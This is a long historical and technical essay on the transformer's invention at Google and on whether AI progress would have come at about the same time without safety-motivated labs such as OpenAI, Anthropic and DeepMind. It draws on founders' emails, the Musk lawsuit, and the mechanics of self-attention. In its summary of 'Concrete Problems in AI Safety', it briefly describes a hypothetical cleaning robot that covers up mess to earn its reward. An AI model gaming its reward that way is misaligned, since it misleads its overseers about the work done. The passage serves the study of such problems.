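# The transformer's invention and spread outside safety-motivated AI labs, and what it shows about whether AI progress was overdetermined

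## What the history of the transformer is meant to show

The transformer is a design for neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots. Researchers at Google published it in 2017 as a better way to translate text. Within a few years Facebook, Microsoft, Nvidia, several Chinese firms and many universities were working with it. So was OpenAI, whose founders' declared aim was to make advanced AI go well for humanity. It built its GPT models on the transformer, and its chatbot ChatGPT set off the commercial AI boom at the end of 2022.

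People now draw on this history in a dispute about responsibility. Some people who fear advanced AI think their own movement sped it up. *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces a comment from the forum LessWrong under the names habryka and Ben Pace. According to the comment, AI alignment research (making AI systems do what people intend), the effective altruism movement and the rationality community, which overlap, played a "pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The comment describes a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines", meaning that powerful AI would be arriving noticeably later if the movement had never existed. The blogger agreed that the influence was remarkable but did not share the regret.

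Google, a company without a safety mission, invented the transformer, and other companies and universities without one adopted and developed the design. Most of what language models can now do depends on it. So the core of AI progress would have come at about the same time if the safety-motivated labs had never existed.

In this dispute, a safety-motivated lab is one whose founders gave reducing the dangers of advanced AI as a main reason for its existence. The motive seems to have been real in at least one important case. Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, traces the worries of Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, to a strategy discussion in October 2013, before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed. But a lab with sincere motives may still have hastened what its founders feared.

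The transformer's history is evidence only against the claim about labs. Gary Marcus makes a different charge in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He blames the people who warned of imminent superhuman AI for speeding it up through hype, arguing that their predictions gave the AI companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that language models were vital to the nation. A movement could do all of that without founding a company.

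### Networks, tokens and compute

A neural network is a very large formula that turns one list of numbers into another. It multiplies and adds the numbers in successive layers, and most of its parameters are the multipliers. A training program starts the parameters at random values, runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the right answer, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions, the outputs become useful. A network's design specifies which numbers combine with which, leaving the values of the parameters to be set by training. The transformer is a design, and GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, is one trained network with that design.

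A language model is a network that predicts text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "the fire burned down the", a good model gives "house" a high probability and "Tuesday" a very low one. The model's error at each step is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The error is about 0.69 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred, so training penalizes confident mistakes heavily. To produce text, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the network again.

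This kind of training needs no human labelling, because the text already contains the answers. Developers can therefore train a model on an enormous body of ordinary writing, a stage called pretraining, before they adapt it to a particular job. That adaptation, called fine-tuning, needs far fewer examples, and with GPT-3 the OpenAI team showed that users could often skip it and put a few examples of the task into the request instead.

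Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It grows with the amount of training text and roughly in proportion to the model's number of parameters. Training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A single processor performing a thousand trillion operations a second would have needed about ten years to do this. Developers therefore divide the work among thousands of processors, and the network's design matters a good deal to how easily they can do this. The recurrent networks that were standard before the transformer read text one token at a time, and each step depended on the result of the previous one. A transformer relates all the positions in a text to one another at once during training, so many processors can share the work.

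### Inventing the design, spreading it, scaling it up

"Google invented the transformer" is true, but people can easily read too much into it, because invention, diffusion and scaling are different things. Invention means finding a design and showing that it works on some task. Diffusion is the design's spread from its inventors to everybody else through papers, code, trained models and researchers who change jobs. Scaling means training much larger versions on much more text with much more compute, and finding that the results justify the cost.

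Invention, spread and scaling require different things. A handful of researchers with a good idea may be enough for an invention. Spread depends on whether the inventors publish and whether outsiders can use what they publish. Scaling takes money, engineers, and a leader willing to pay for a result that nobody has yet seen. An organisation can be indispensable for one of these and irrelevant to another. If Google had kept its design secret, it would still have been the inventor, but the rest of the industry would have had to arrive at the design independently.

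OpenAI is the obvious example of a lab that may have mattered for scaling without inventing the transformer. The essayist Gwern, in *OpenAI mojo*, recalls that in 2020 it had far fewer resources than DeepMind, Google Brain or FAIR, Facebook's AI research lab. In Gwern's account, OpenAI stood out for its researchers' taste. They bet heavily on scaling laws (fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data or compute) and on learning from unlabelled text, just as both began to produce results. This is one observer's judgement in hindsight, and Gwern credits not only Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei from the safety team but also Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever, whom Gwern does not place in that team. But if it is even half right, we cannot infer who made that bet from who designed the transformer in 2017.

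*The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, an essay of invented history, illustrates how the transformer could be invented years before anyone scaled it up. It imagines a world in which nobody took the dangers of AI seriously and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never existed. Researchers still invent the transformer to solve the same practical problems in machine translation, and companies adopt it because it is easy to run in parallel. But for years nobody tries making the models much bigger. Cloud companies sell language models a little better than GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, as dull infrastructure. The first model with a trillion parameters arrives years later than it did in reality and gets little attention.

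The author correctly says that none of this is evidence. It does show that someone can consistently believe both that Google would have invented the transformer regardless and that the safety-motivated labs brought large language models forward by years. Drawing a conclusion about the timing of AI progress from the origin of the design also requires an argument about scaling.

### What "overdetermined" means

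According to the reply, AI progress was *overdetermined*. Suppose a pan catches fire in the kitchen on the same night that a faulty wire separately sets the attic alight, and either fire alone would have burned the house down by morning. The loss of the house is overdetermined because it would still have burned down that night if only one of the fires had been prevented.

More exactly, an outcome is overdetermined with respect to one of its causes if it would have come about at nearly the same time had that cause been missing. Write *T* for the date on which the outcome really occurred, and *T*₋c for the date on which it would have occurred without the cause *c*. The delay is then

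*D*(*c*) = *T*₋c − *T*

and the outcome is overdetermined with respect to *c* when *D*(*c*) is close to zero. If the outcome would never have occurred at all, the delay is infinite.

Philosophers often reserve the term for cases like the two fires, in which both causes are actually at work. The definition here also covers a backup cause that never took effect, such as a wire that would have shorted an hour later in a house the kitchen fire had already destroyed. In most of the arguments about AI, the backup is another team that would have found the same design or trained the same model a little later. Such backups are hard to verify because a discovery tends to leave few traces when someone else makes it first.

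A counterfactual should also specify what else is removed along with the cause. Without OpenAI, its researchers would presumably have worked elsewhere, and some of them might have pushed for larger models at Google. Another counterfactual keeps OpenAI and removes only the staff who joined it out of concern about safety. There is no reason to expect the same delay in both cases.

People who call AI progress overdetermined can mean either of two things by it:

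- **Robust to removing the safety-motivated labs.** Take all of these labs away together, leave Google and everyone else in place, and the delay is small.
- **Robust to removing any single actor.** Take away any one organisation, whichever it is and Google included, and the delay is small.

Neither claim implies the other. Suppose the pan was the only fire, and a lodger was smoking harmlessly on the balcony. The house would have burned down without the lodger, but not without the pan. Similarly, AI progress could have depended heavily on Google and not at all on the safety-motivated labs, if nobody else was close to finding the transformer or something as good.

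Now imagine two brothers who each set a fire, either of which would have done the job. Keep one brother at home and the house still burns. Keep both at home and it stands. Progress could likewise survive the loss of any one lab and yet slow down if several disappeared at once, because the safety-motivated labs had been one another's backups. (The real case is more tangled than the brothers, since Anthropic's founders came out of OpenAI. Without OpenAI there might well have been no Anthropic either.)

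The dispute about responsibility depends on whether AI would have progressed without the safety-motivated labs. Someone who calls AI progress *inevitable* usually means something stronger, that no particular company was needed. The transformer's invention at Google supports the weaker claim but, if anything, makes the stronger one harder to defend, because the design did come from one company and we would want to know who else was close to developing it.

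### Why the date matters

The definition includes "nearly the same time" because a delay can matter. If the wiring would have burned the house down three years later anyway, tonight's fire still made a difference to the family. Without it, they would have had three more years in the house and might have had the wiring repaired. An event that would otherwise have come three years later was therefore not overdetermined in the sense relevant to this dispute. Most useful technologies arrive eventually, so almost nobody disputes that "someone would have done it eventually," and the claim settles very little.

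The participants are arguing about delays of that size. In a discussion under a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs ...*, one commenter estimates that people with effective-altruist or longtermist motives working at OpenAI sped up progress by six months to three years. (Longtermists give great weight to the effects of present choices on the far future.) The commenter thinks the money given to the lab mattered very little by comparison, and adds that most people in such conversations guess a smaller speed-up. This is a personal estimate of the effect of those people, not of the lab's existence. If the speed-up was six months, it is arguable that progress would have come at "nearly the same time" without them, but not if it was three years.

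How much a three-year shift matters depends on what one expects to happen next. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even among those who fear extreme risks such as an AI takeover, most think these are more likely to be a few years away than a few months, and that outsiders hotly contest many of the premises. For someone who expects the danger in three years, labs that brought AI forward by three years have halved the time to prepare, though the shift matters little to someone who expects nothing drastic for half a century. So there is no neutral cut-off for what counts as the same time. A few months is close enough for most purposes, and three years is too long. For delays in between, it is more useful to state the estimated length than to argue over whether they count.

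A delay to one milestone need not delay the next. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* imagines that companies begin to scale years late, while chips keep improving. When the companies start spending heavily at the start of 2027, they buy that year's hardware, and their models improve much faster than models did in reality. They end up roughly level with those in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid AI progress. If something like that is right, the arrival of a model like GPT-3 in 2020 was not overdetermined, but the arrival of far more powerful systems a decade later may have been. Claims that "AI progress" would have come anyway therefore need to specify both an outcome and a date. The essay also questions whether the slower start would have helped anyone prepare, because in that world nobody had raised the safety problems that people might have used the extra years to solve.

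## Which labs count as safety-motivated

Any estimate of how much later AI would have arrived without the safety-motivated labs depends on which labs count as safety-motivated. The definition above is based on the founders' stated reasons. Definitions based on a lab's published policy, the share of its work that goes into safety, or the motives of the people on a particular project would give different lists.

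Founding statements are useful because they have a date and an author, but they are partly advertisements. OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015 with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. Three days earlier, Musk had written to Altman that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent. His message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong of emails that emerged from Musk's later lawsuit or were published by OpenAI. A recruiting text can be sincere, but it is worth checking against what the founders wrote in private.

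Labs change their policies, so for a history of 2017 to 2022 the relevant policies are those in force at the time. In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Euronews (2026) reports that the principles OpenAI issued in April 2026 omit this promise, although the old Charter, including the promise, was still on its website in June. Even when applied to the policies of the time, a policy test is loose, because it would count Google as safety-motivated when Google is supposed to be the contrast. In its AI Principles of June 2018, Google promised to build and test its systems for safety.

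OpenAI would not count as safety-motivated if safety had to make up most of a lab's work. Clark (2018), testifying to Congress on OpenAI's behalf, said that much of its research was about "pushing the frontiers of AI capabilities" in specific areas, and listed safety as one contribution among several. Safety's share of a lab's work is also hard to measure, because some research serves both safety and capabilities. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour, asked which was better, trained a second network to predict the answers, and rewarded the system according to that network's predictions. This was safety research, meant to get a system to do what people want when nobody can write the goal down. OpenAI later used a version of the method to turn its language models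 into ChatGPT, so the same work could fairly be counted as either safety or capabilities research.

Judging labs only by the motives of the individuals who work there gives odd results. By Scott Alexander's account, Dario Amodei was already worried about AI in 2013. He later worked on speech recognition at Baidu, the Chinese search company, then moved to Google Brain, one of Google's AI labs, and joined OpenAI in 2016. By this test, Baidu's speech recogniser would be a partly safety-motivated project.

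For the years 2017 to 2022, the tests give roughly these answers:

| Lab | Founders' reasons | Published policy | Most of the work | Some of the staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic (from 2021) | Yes | Yes | Arguable | Yes |
| DeepMind | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Google Brain | No | In general terms | No | Yes |
| Facebook, Microsoft, Nvidia, Baidu | No | At most in general terms | No | A few |

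### Why Altman, Musk and the others founded OpenAI

OpenAI's founding announcement is weaker evidence of a safety motivation than one might expect. OpenAI (2015) described a non-profit company that would advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity. It gave half a sentence to how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly", and did not mention safety research. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reprinted the release on the day it came out for the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology. In that copy, OpenAI's founders want AI distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's site lacks the word "safely". One word can't support much of a conclusion, but it is the closest thing to a safety condition in the text, and someone who relied on the current page would miss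 it.

The private correspondence is more explicit. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. A month later he proposed a lab in which safety would be "a first-class requirement". By November he was planning bylaws requiring the board's consent before the lab released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity.

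Altman's reasoning in the first of these emails depends on AI progress being overdetermined. If AI was coming anyway, a new lab could change who built it without much changing when it was built. That belief was convenient for someone about to start an AI lab, and he gave no argument for it in the email. Still, the email shows that the founders had considered timing and reached a conclusion that suited them.

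The founders feared both that people would lose control of a powerful AI and that a single person or company would control it. The second fear takes up more of the surviving correspondence. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won. In September 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two other founders, told him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create one, but objected that the structure Musk wanted for a new for-profit OpenAI would let Musk become the dictator. OpenAI is a weaker case if "safety" means only the control of AI systems, but the definition used here covers the dangers of advanced AI in general, so both fears count.

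Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying the non-profit mission came to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Mint's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman Day 2* reports Musk's testimony that he wanted a counterweight to Google after its co-founder Larry Page dismissed his worries about safety and called him a "speciesist" for favouring humans. Brockman testified that the mission had always been his first goal, according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026).

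Both men were describing their own motives more than ten years later, with a lot of money at stake, and older documents complicate both accounts. Musk told the jury that he could have started OpenAI as a for-profit and chose not to. But in a November 2015 email, he wrote that an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit would probably be better. OpenAI published that email in its own selection of the correspondence. Fortune (2026) quotes Brockman's private notes from September 2017, in which he asked himself what would take him to a billion dollars. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman defended the later for-profit structure by saying that OpenAI could not otherwise have raised enough money to develop safe and powerful AI.

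The jury rejected Musk's claims in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The judge had told the lawyers that this was not a trial on the safety risks of AI, and the verdict is weak evidence of what anyone wanted in 2015. The emails from that year are better evidence because they were written before the dispute, although the parties to a lawsuit chose many of the ones now public. They suggest that fear of what AI might do was a real reason for founding OpenAI, along with rivalry with Google and personal ambition. The definition requires only that this fear be a main reason, so OpenAI qualifies.

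### DeepMind and Anthropic

DeepMind is harder to classify. Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg named AI as his number one risk for the century, ahead of an engineered virus. When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders secured a promise of an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology, though Google never disclosed its members. But DeepMind's slogan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, with no mention of reducing AI's dangers. The founders seem to have been worried about AI, but that may not be why they started the company.

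Google's ownership is a reason not to count DeepMind as safety-motivated. From 2014, a company without a safety mission funded DeepMind and could have redirected or closed it. But when Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) compared company labs by their papers, training runs and inventions in *Who is leading in AI?*, they counted DeepMind separately from Google because it had long had "significant operational independence". That arrangement ended in 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain.

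Their data also suggest that counting DeepMind as safety-motivated makes little difference to which group of labs invented the parts of a language model. They looked at which innovations the developers of the ten largest documented language models had adopted. Those from Google's other labs, including the transformer, came up most often. OpenAI's came up about a third as often, followed by those from Meta (Facebook's parent company) and DeepMind. DeepMind's classification makes more difference to which group first used computing power on a very large scale, because its AlphaGo programs, which played the board game Go, set the record for training compute that OpenAI then caught up with.

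Anthropic clearly passes the founding test, more so than OpenAI. Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded it in 2021 as an AI safety and research company. But by then the transformer was four years old and GPT-3 had been out for a year, so counting Anthropic makes almost no difference to the history of the transformer's invention and early spread. Its founders influenced that period more through their work at OpenAI.

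### The labs without a safety mission

Google Brain and Google Research don't count as safety-motivated because Google set them up to advance AI and improve its products, and its researchers developed the transformer to translate text better. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described Musk's forebodings about AI as "hysterical" and the danger as "farfetched", according to an April 2016 New York Times query to Musk's office that is now among the published emails. Andrew Ng, then Baidu's chief scientist, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

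Microsoft and Nvidia had commercial reasons to work on AI, but Microsoft was involved with OpenAI from early on. In September 2016 it offered the lab $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, and asked in return for help promoting its cloud service. Microsoft dropped the request for promotion after Musk replied that the terms made him feel nauseous. Cottier and colleagues note that Microsoft helped OpenAI scale up quickly after the two formed a larger partnership in 2019. Without OpenAI, Microsoft would still have had the same computers and money, but nobody knows what it would have done with them.

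A lab can have a charitable purpose without having a safety mission, as the Allen Institute for AI did. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, founded it in 2014 as a non-profit to do AI research for the common good. Its first head, Oren Etzioni, publicly disputed that superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. University researchers are too varied to share a single motive. Stuart Russell, who testified for Musk's side about the dangers of a race to AGI, runs a centre at Berkeley devoted to keeping AI beneficial, but most of his colleagues in the computer science department worked on other things.

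### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the people who moved

In June 2016 six researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the papers that made the subject respectable among machine-learning researchers. Three of them, Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané, worked at Google Brain. The others were John Schulman of OpenAI, Paul Christiano of Berkeley and Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford. They set out five problems, using a cleaning robot as the running example:

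- It might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean.
- If rewarded for seeing no mess, it might cover the mess up.
- Its owners cannot check every decision it makes.
- While experimenting with new ways to clean, it might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- What it learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" makes it hard to divide labs neatly, because it shows that Google Brain was funding some of the best-known safety research of the time when OpenAI was six months old. If doing safety research made a lab safety-motivated, Google Brain would count, and the transformer would have been invented at a safety-motivated lab. The argument that it came from elsewhere would then fail only because of how the term was defined. This is a good reason to classify labs by why they exist rather than by individual papers.

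The authors' later careers support the same choice. Amodei left for OpenAI within weeks, Christiano soon followed, and Olah joined them in 2018. Amodei and Olah then helped found Anthropic. People who cared about AI safety could work on it at Google, but several evidently preferred a lab that existed partly for that purpose.

Not all movement between the labs was of this kind. Sutskever came to OpenAI from Google Brain. Ian Goodfellow, whom Brockman described in February 2016 as the best person there, followed him that year and returned to Google a year later. Brockman's emails on pay suggest that the labs were bidding for the same small group of people. DeepMind had offered Schulman $250,000 a year, and FAIR had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba about $1.25 million. OpenAI initially offered its founding team $175,000 each, so Zaremba turned down far more money to join. That is some evidence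 of conviction, although a researcher might also accept lower pay for freedom to publish or a place among the founders. Altman thought his recruits were "all motivated by the mission", but on launch day he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 to fend off DeepMind.

### Whether the motives changed what the labs did

A sceptic can accept all of this and still argue that it made no difference. OpenAI hired the same people as Google, bought the same chips and trained ever larger models. In its Charter, OpenAI gave its mission as the reason to compete, since it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society. Its early openness was partly tactical. Sutskever wrote in January 2016 that sharing everything was the right short-term strategy for recruitment, and that it would make sense to be less open as AI drew nearer. Musk has since come close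 to the sceptical view. In July 2026, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), he said that founding OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, had unintentionally accelerated the race he hoped to slow. He owns a competing AI company, so he is not a neutral witness, and at the trial the judge remarked on the tension between his fears and his business.

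Safety concerns have sometimes affected when labs released their models. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for months in 2019 because it feared misuse. Anthropic, by its own account in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before releasing it to the public. If it had released Claude then, the chatbot boom might have begun earlier. Employees also raised safety concerns. 爱范儿's *那个当面把马斯克怼到破防的刺头，也离开 OpenAI 了* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology outlet, retells the testimony of Joshua Achiam, a young OpenAI researcher. He interrupted Musk's farewell speech to the staff in February 2018 to tell him that his plan to pursue AGI at Tesla sounded like an unsafe race. Musk called him a jackass. Amodei and a colleague, David Luan, later gave Achiam a trophy urging him never to stop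 being "a jackass for safety".

These cases mostly concern what the labs released and what their staff argued about. The sceptic has the stronger argument on the decision that matters most for timing, which is whether to train larger models, because OpenAI's concern about safety did not stop it from scaling up.

The sceptical view matters more for assigning responsibility than for the counterfactual, since removing OpenAI from history removes everything it did, whatever its motives. One commenter under the published emails suspects that another complaint would have served as well as Musk's quarrel with Page, and that people like Musk and Altman would have found some reason to build AGI themselves. If so, a lab much like OpenAI might have appeared even without a safety movement, and the movement would deserve less of the blame for it. Musk's testimony contradicts this, but he is unlikely to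 know whether he would have found another reason.

### A narrow list and a wide one

The narrow list includes only OpenAI and Anthropic. Both pass the founding test, and no company without a safety mission owned either. Microsoft's funding limits OpenAI's independence, but Microsoft did not buy OpenAI as Google bought DeepMind. The narrow list also suits a question about the transformer, because Google developed the design while it owned DeepMind and could draw on both its own researchers and DeepMind's.

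The wide list adds DeepMind. Legg's early warnings and the terms of the sale to Google are evidence that concern about AI shaped the company, and it later did safety research with OpenAI. Another reason to include DeepMind is that habryka and Ben Pace accused it too. A defence that counted DeepMind as part of Google would answer only part of their accusation.

The claim that AI would have progressed without the safety-motivated labs is harder to support under the wide list, because DeepMind's research must be set aside as well as OpenAI's. DeepMind is also one of the teams that might have filled the gap if OpenAI had never existed. Neither list counts Google Brain, Google Research, FAIR, Microsoft, Nvidia, Baidu, the Allen Institute or the universities as safety-motivated.

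## How the transformer was invented at Google

In 2016 the best neural systems for machine translation were still recurrent networks. As it reads, a recurrent network keeps a running summary of the tokens so far, a list of numbers that engineers call the hidden state. At token *t* it computes

*h*ₜ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *h*ₜ₋₁)

where *x*ₜ represents the current token and *h*ₜ₋₁ is the summary up to the previous one. The fiftieth summary requires the forty-ninth, so a sentence of fifty tokens takes fifty steps in a row. This wastes the chips. Graphics processors (GPUs), on which labs train their networks, are fast because they do thousands of multiplications at once, and a single step of a recurrent network may not give them enough to do. Engineers can fill the gap by training on many sentences side by side, but long sentences take up a lot of memory, which limits how many will fit.

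Recurrent networks also have trouble relating distant words. Information from the first word of a sentence reaches the last word only through the summaries made at each word in between, and it tends to fade along the way. The LSTM, the most widely used recurrent network, reduces this fading but still processes words in order.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which got rid of recurrence. Each position in a transformer takes information directly from all the others through an operation called self-attention.

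### Self-attention on three words

The transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. It multiplies each token's vector by three matrices of learned parameters to get three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. How closely one token's query matches another token's key determines how much of the second token's value goes into the new representation of the first.

Take the sentence "Anna hurt herself". To represent "herself" well, the network needs information about Anna. Suppose that queries and keys have two entries each, and that the query for "herself" is (2, 1). The other numbers are also invented:

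| Word | Key | Query · key | Divided by √2 | *e* to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (2, 0) | 4 | 2.83 | 16.9 | 0.73 | (4, 0) |
| hurt | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 2.0 | 0.09 | (0, 4) |
| herself | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 4.1 | 0.18 | (1, 1) |

The third column holds dot products, each found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. For "Anna" this gives 2×2 + 1×0 = 4. The network divides each dot product by √2 and then applies the softmax, which raises *e* to each score and divides by the total, 23.1, so that the weights are positive and add up to one. The new vector for "herself" is the weighted average of the three values, about (3.1, 0.5), and comes mostly from "Anna".

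In practice the network does this for every word at once. Stack the queries of all the words as the rows of a matrix *Q*, and the keys and values likewise as *K* and *V*, and the whole operation is

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*ₖ) *V*

where *d*ₖ is the number of entries in a key, here two. The product *QK*ᵀ is a grid containing the dot product of every query with every key, three by three in this case and fifty by fifty for a sentence of fifty tokens. No entry in the grid depends on any other, so a GPU can compute them all together.

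Dividing by √*d*ₖ makes little difference when the vectors have two entries, but Vaswani and colleagues used 64. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product is a sum of 64 terms and has variance 64, so a typical score is about 8 away from zero. When two scores differ by 8, one weight is about 3,000 times the other (*e*⁸ ≈ 2,981). Small changes to the parameters then barely alter the weights, which leaves training with little information about how to adjust those parameters. Dividing by √64 = 8 brings a typical score back to about 1 away from zero. The team suspected that large scores were why unscaled dot products did worse with long vectors, but did not test this separately.

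The network learns any connection between "herself" and "Anna" during training, which sets the matrices that produce queries, keys and values. The connection appears because it lowers the error. When the researchers plotted the attention weights inside a trained model, they found several places where the representation of "making" drew heavily on the distant words "more difficult", which complete the phrase. In two other places, "its" seemed to draw on the noun it stood for.

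### Heads, positions and layers

A single weighted average blends everything together, which is a drawback when a word relates to other words in several ways. The transformer therefore runs eight smaller attention operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. It joins their outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one more matrix. Each head works with vectors an eighth of the full length, so eight heads take about as much computation as one full-size head. Translation quality was measured in BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely machine translations match the wording of human ones. It was 0.9 points lower with one head than with eight, and 0.4 points lower with 32.

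A weighted average also takes no account of order. "Anna hurt Ben" and "Ben hurt Anna" contain the same keys and values, so self-attention alone would give each word the same result in both sentences. The fix was to add to each token's vector a second vector that depends only on its position. Its entries come in pairs:

PE(*pos*, 2*i*) = sin(*pos* / 10000^(2*i*/*d*))

PE(*pos*, 2*i*+1) = cos(*pos* / 10000^(2*i*/*d*))

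Here *pos* is the position, *i* numbers the pairs, and *d* is the length of the vector, 512 in the standard model. Some of these waves repeat about every six positions and others only after tens of thousands, so together they identify each position in the sentence, as the hands of a clock together show the time. The team also tried position vectors learned in training, which gave nearly identical results. It kept the waves, hoping they would work on sentences longer than any in the training data.

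After the attention step in each layer, a small ordinary network processes every position separately. The 2017 model has six such layers in its encoder, which reads the source sentence, and six in its decoder, which writes the translation one token at a time. Each decoder layer also has an attention operation whose queries come from the decoder and whose keys and values come from the encoder, so the translation can use information from any part of the source sentence.

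During training the decoder receives the whole correct translation at once and could copy the next word from it. To prevent this, the software replaces the scores for later words with minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero. In the translation "Anna hurt herself", the position of "hurt" can draw on "Anna" and on itself but not on "herself". The model can therefore learn to predict every word of the sentence at the same time. When it translates new text, it still produces one token at a time, so the gain from parallel processing comes mostly in training.

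Vaswani and colleagues compared the main types of layer for a sequence of *n* tokens, each represented by a vector of length *d*. A convolutional layer, the third type, combines each token with its neighbours in a window of width *k*. The entries show how the quantities grow, without constant factors.

| Type of layer | Arithmetic per layer | Steps that must run in sequence | Longest path between two tokens |
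|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | *n*² · *d* | 1 | 1 |
| Recurrent | *n* · *d*² | *n* | *n* |
| Convolutional | *k* · *n* · *d*² | 1 | log*ₖ* *n* |

For a sentence of 50 tokens and vectors of length 512, self-attention needs about 1.3 million operations by this estimate, and a recurrent layer needs about 13 million. The recurrent layer also needs 50 sequential steps, while self-attention needs one. But the number of operations in self-attention grows with the square of the text's length. For a text of 5,000 tokens, it needs about ten times as many operations as the recurrent layer, although a GPU can still do them in parallel. The team was translating sentences, for which self-attention was clearly the better choice. For very long texts, the team suggested letting each position attend only to nearby positions.

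### Where the parts came from

Most of these parts were older than the transformer. Attention came to machine translation from Yoshua Bengio's laboratory at the University of Montreal. In the earliest neural translators, the encoder compressed a whole sentence into one vector of fixed length, and the decoder produced the translation from that vector alone. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that this was a bottleneck. They kept a separate vector for every source word and gave the decoder a weighted average of these vectors, with new weights for each word it wrote. As in the transformer, the weights came from applying a softmax to a set of scores, but a small neural network computed those scores, whereas the transformer uses dot products.

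Bahdanau and colleagues trained recurrent translators with and without attention on the same 348 million words of English and French text, and tested them on 3,003 new sentences. Attention raised the score from 17.82 to 26.75 BLEU. The plain model got much worse as sentences grew longer. In one example it translated a definition of a doctor's admitting privileges correctly as far as "a medical centre" and then strayed from the original meaning. The model with attention continued to perform well even on sentences of fifty words or more. It still scored below the best conventional system, which reached 33.30, mainly because its vocabulary was limited to 30,000 words in each language. On sentences without unknown words, a version trained for longer slightly outscored the conventional system.

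Bahdanau's model compared words of the translation with words of the original, and both its encoder and its decoder were still recurrent. Self-attention compares words within the same text. Cheng, Dong and Lapata, at the University of Edinburgh, used it in *Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading* (2016) and called it intra-attention. They gave an LSTM a memory with a separate entry for every token it had read, and used attention to relate the entries to one another. Their results on three tasks matched or beat the best then available. They also noted that the idea could work in other types of network, but they did not try removing the LSTM.

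In 2016 Ankur Parikh, Oscar Täckström, Dipanjan Das and Jakob Uszkoreit at Google published a "decomposable attention" model for determining whether one sentence follows from another. It contained no recurrent network and matched the best results with about a tenth of the parameters of LSTM models, though comparing two short sentences is much easier than translating. In 2017 Zhouhan Lin and others in Montreal and at IBM used self-attention on top of an LSTM to turn a sentence into a general-purpose representation. Researchers at Facebook and New York University had taken a different approach in 2015 with end-to-end memory networks, which applied attention repeatedly to a stored text to answer simple questions and predict words.

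Other researchers addressed the slowness of recurrent networks by using convolutional layers instead of self-attention. Convolutional layers can process all the positions in a sentence in parallel. DeepMind's ByteNet (2016) and Facebook's ConvS2S (May 2017) used them for translation, and Łukasz Kaiser and Samy Bengio at Google also had a convolutional design. In all of these models, information had to pass through several layers to get from one word to a distant one. The number of layers grew with the logarithm of the distance in ByteNet and in proportion to the distance in ConvS2S.

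Some smaller parts of the transformer came from other institutions. The transformer adds the input of every attention operation back to its output, which helps training signals get through a deep stack of layers. This technique came from image recognition research at Microsoft. The transformer then rescales the result using a method from the University of Toronto, and the method it used to split German words into pieces came from Edinburgh.

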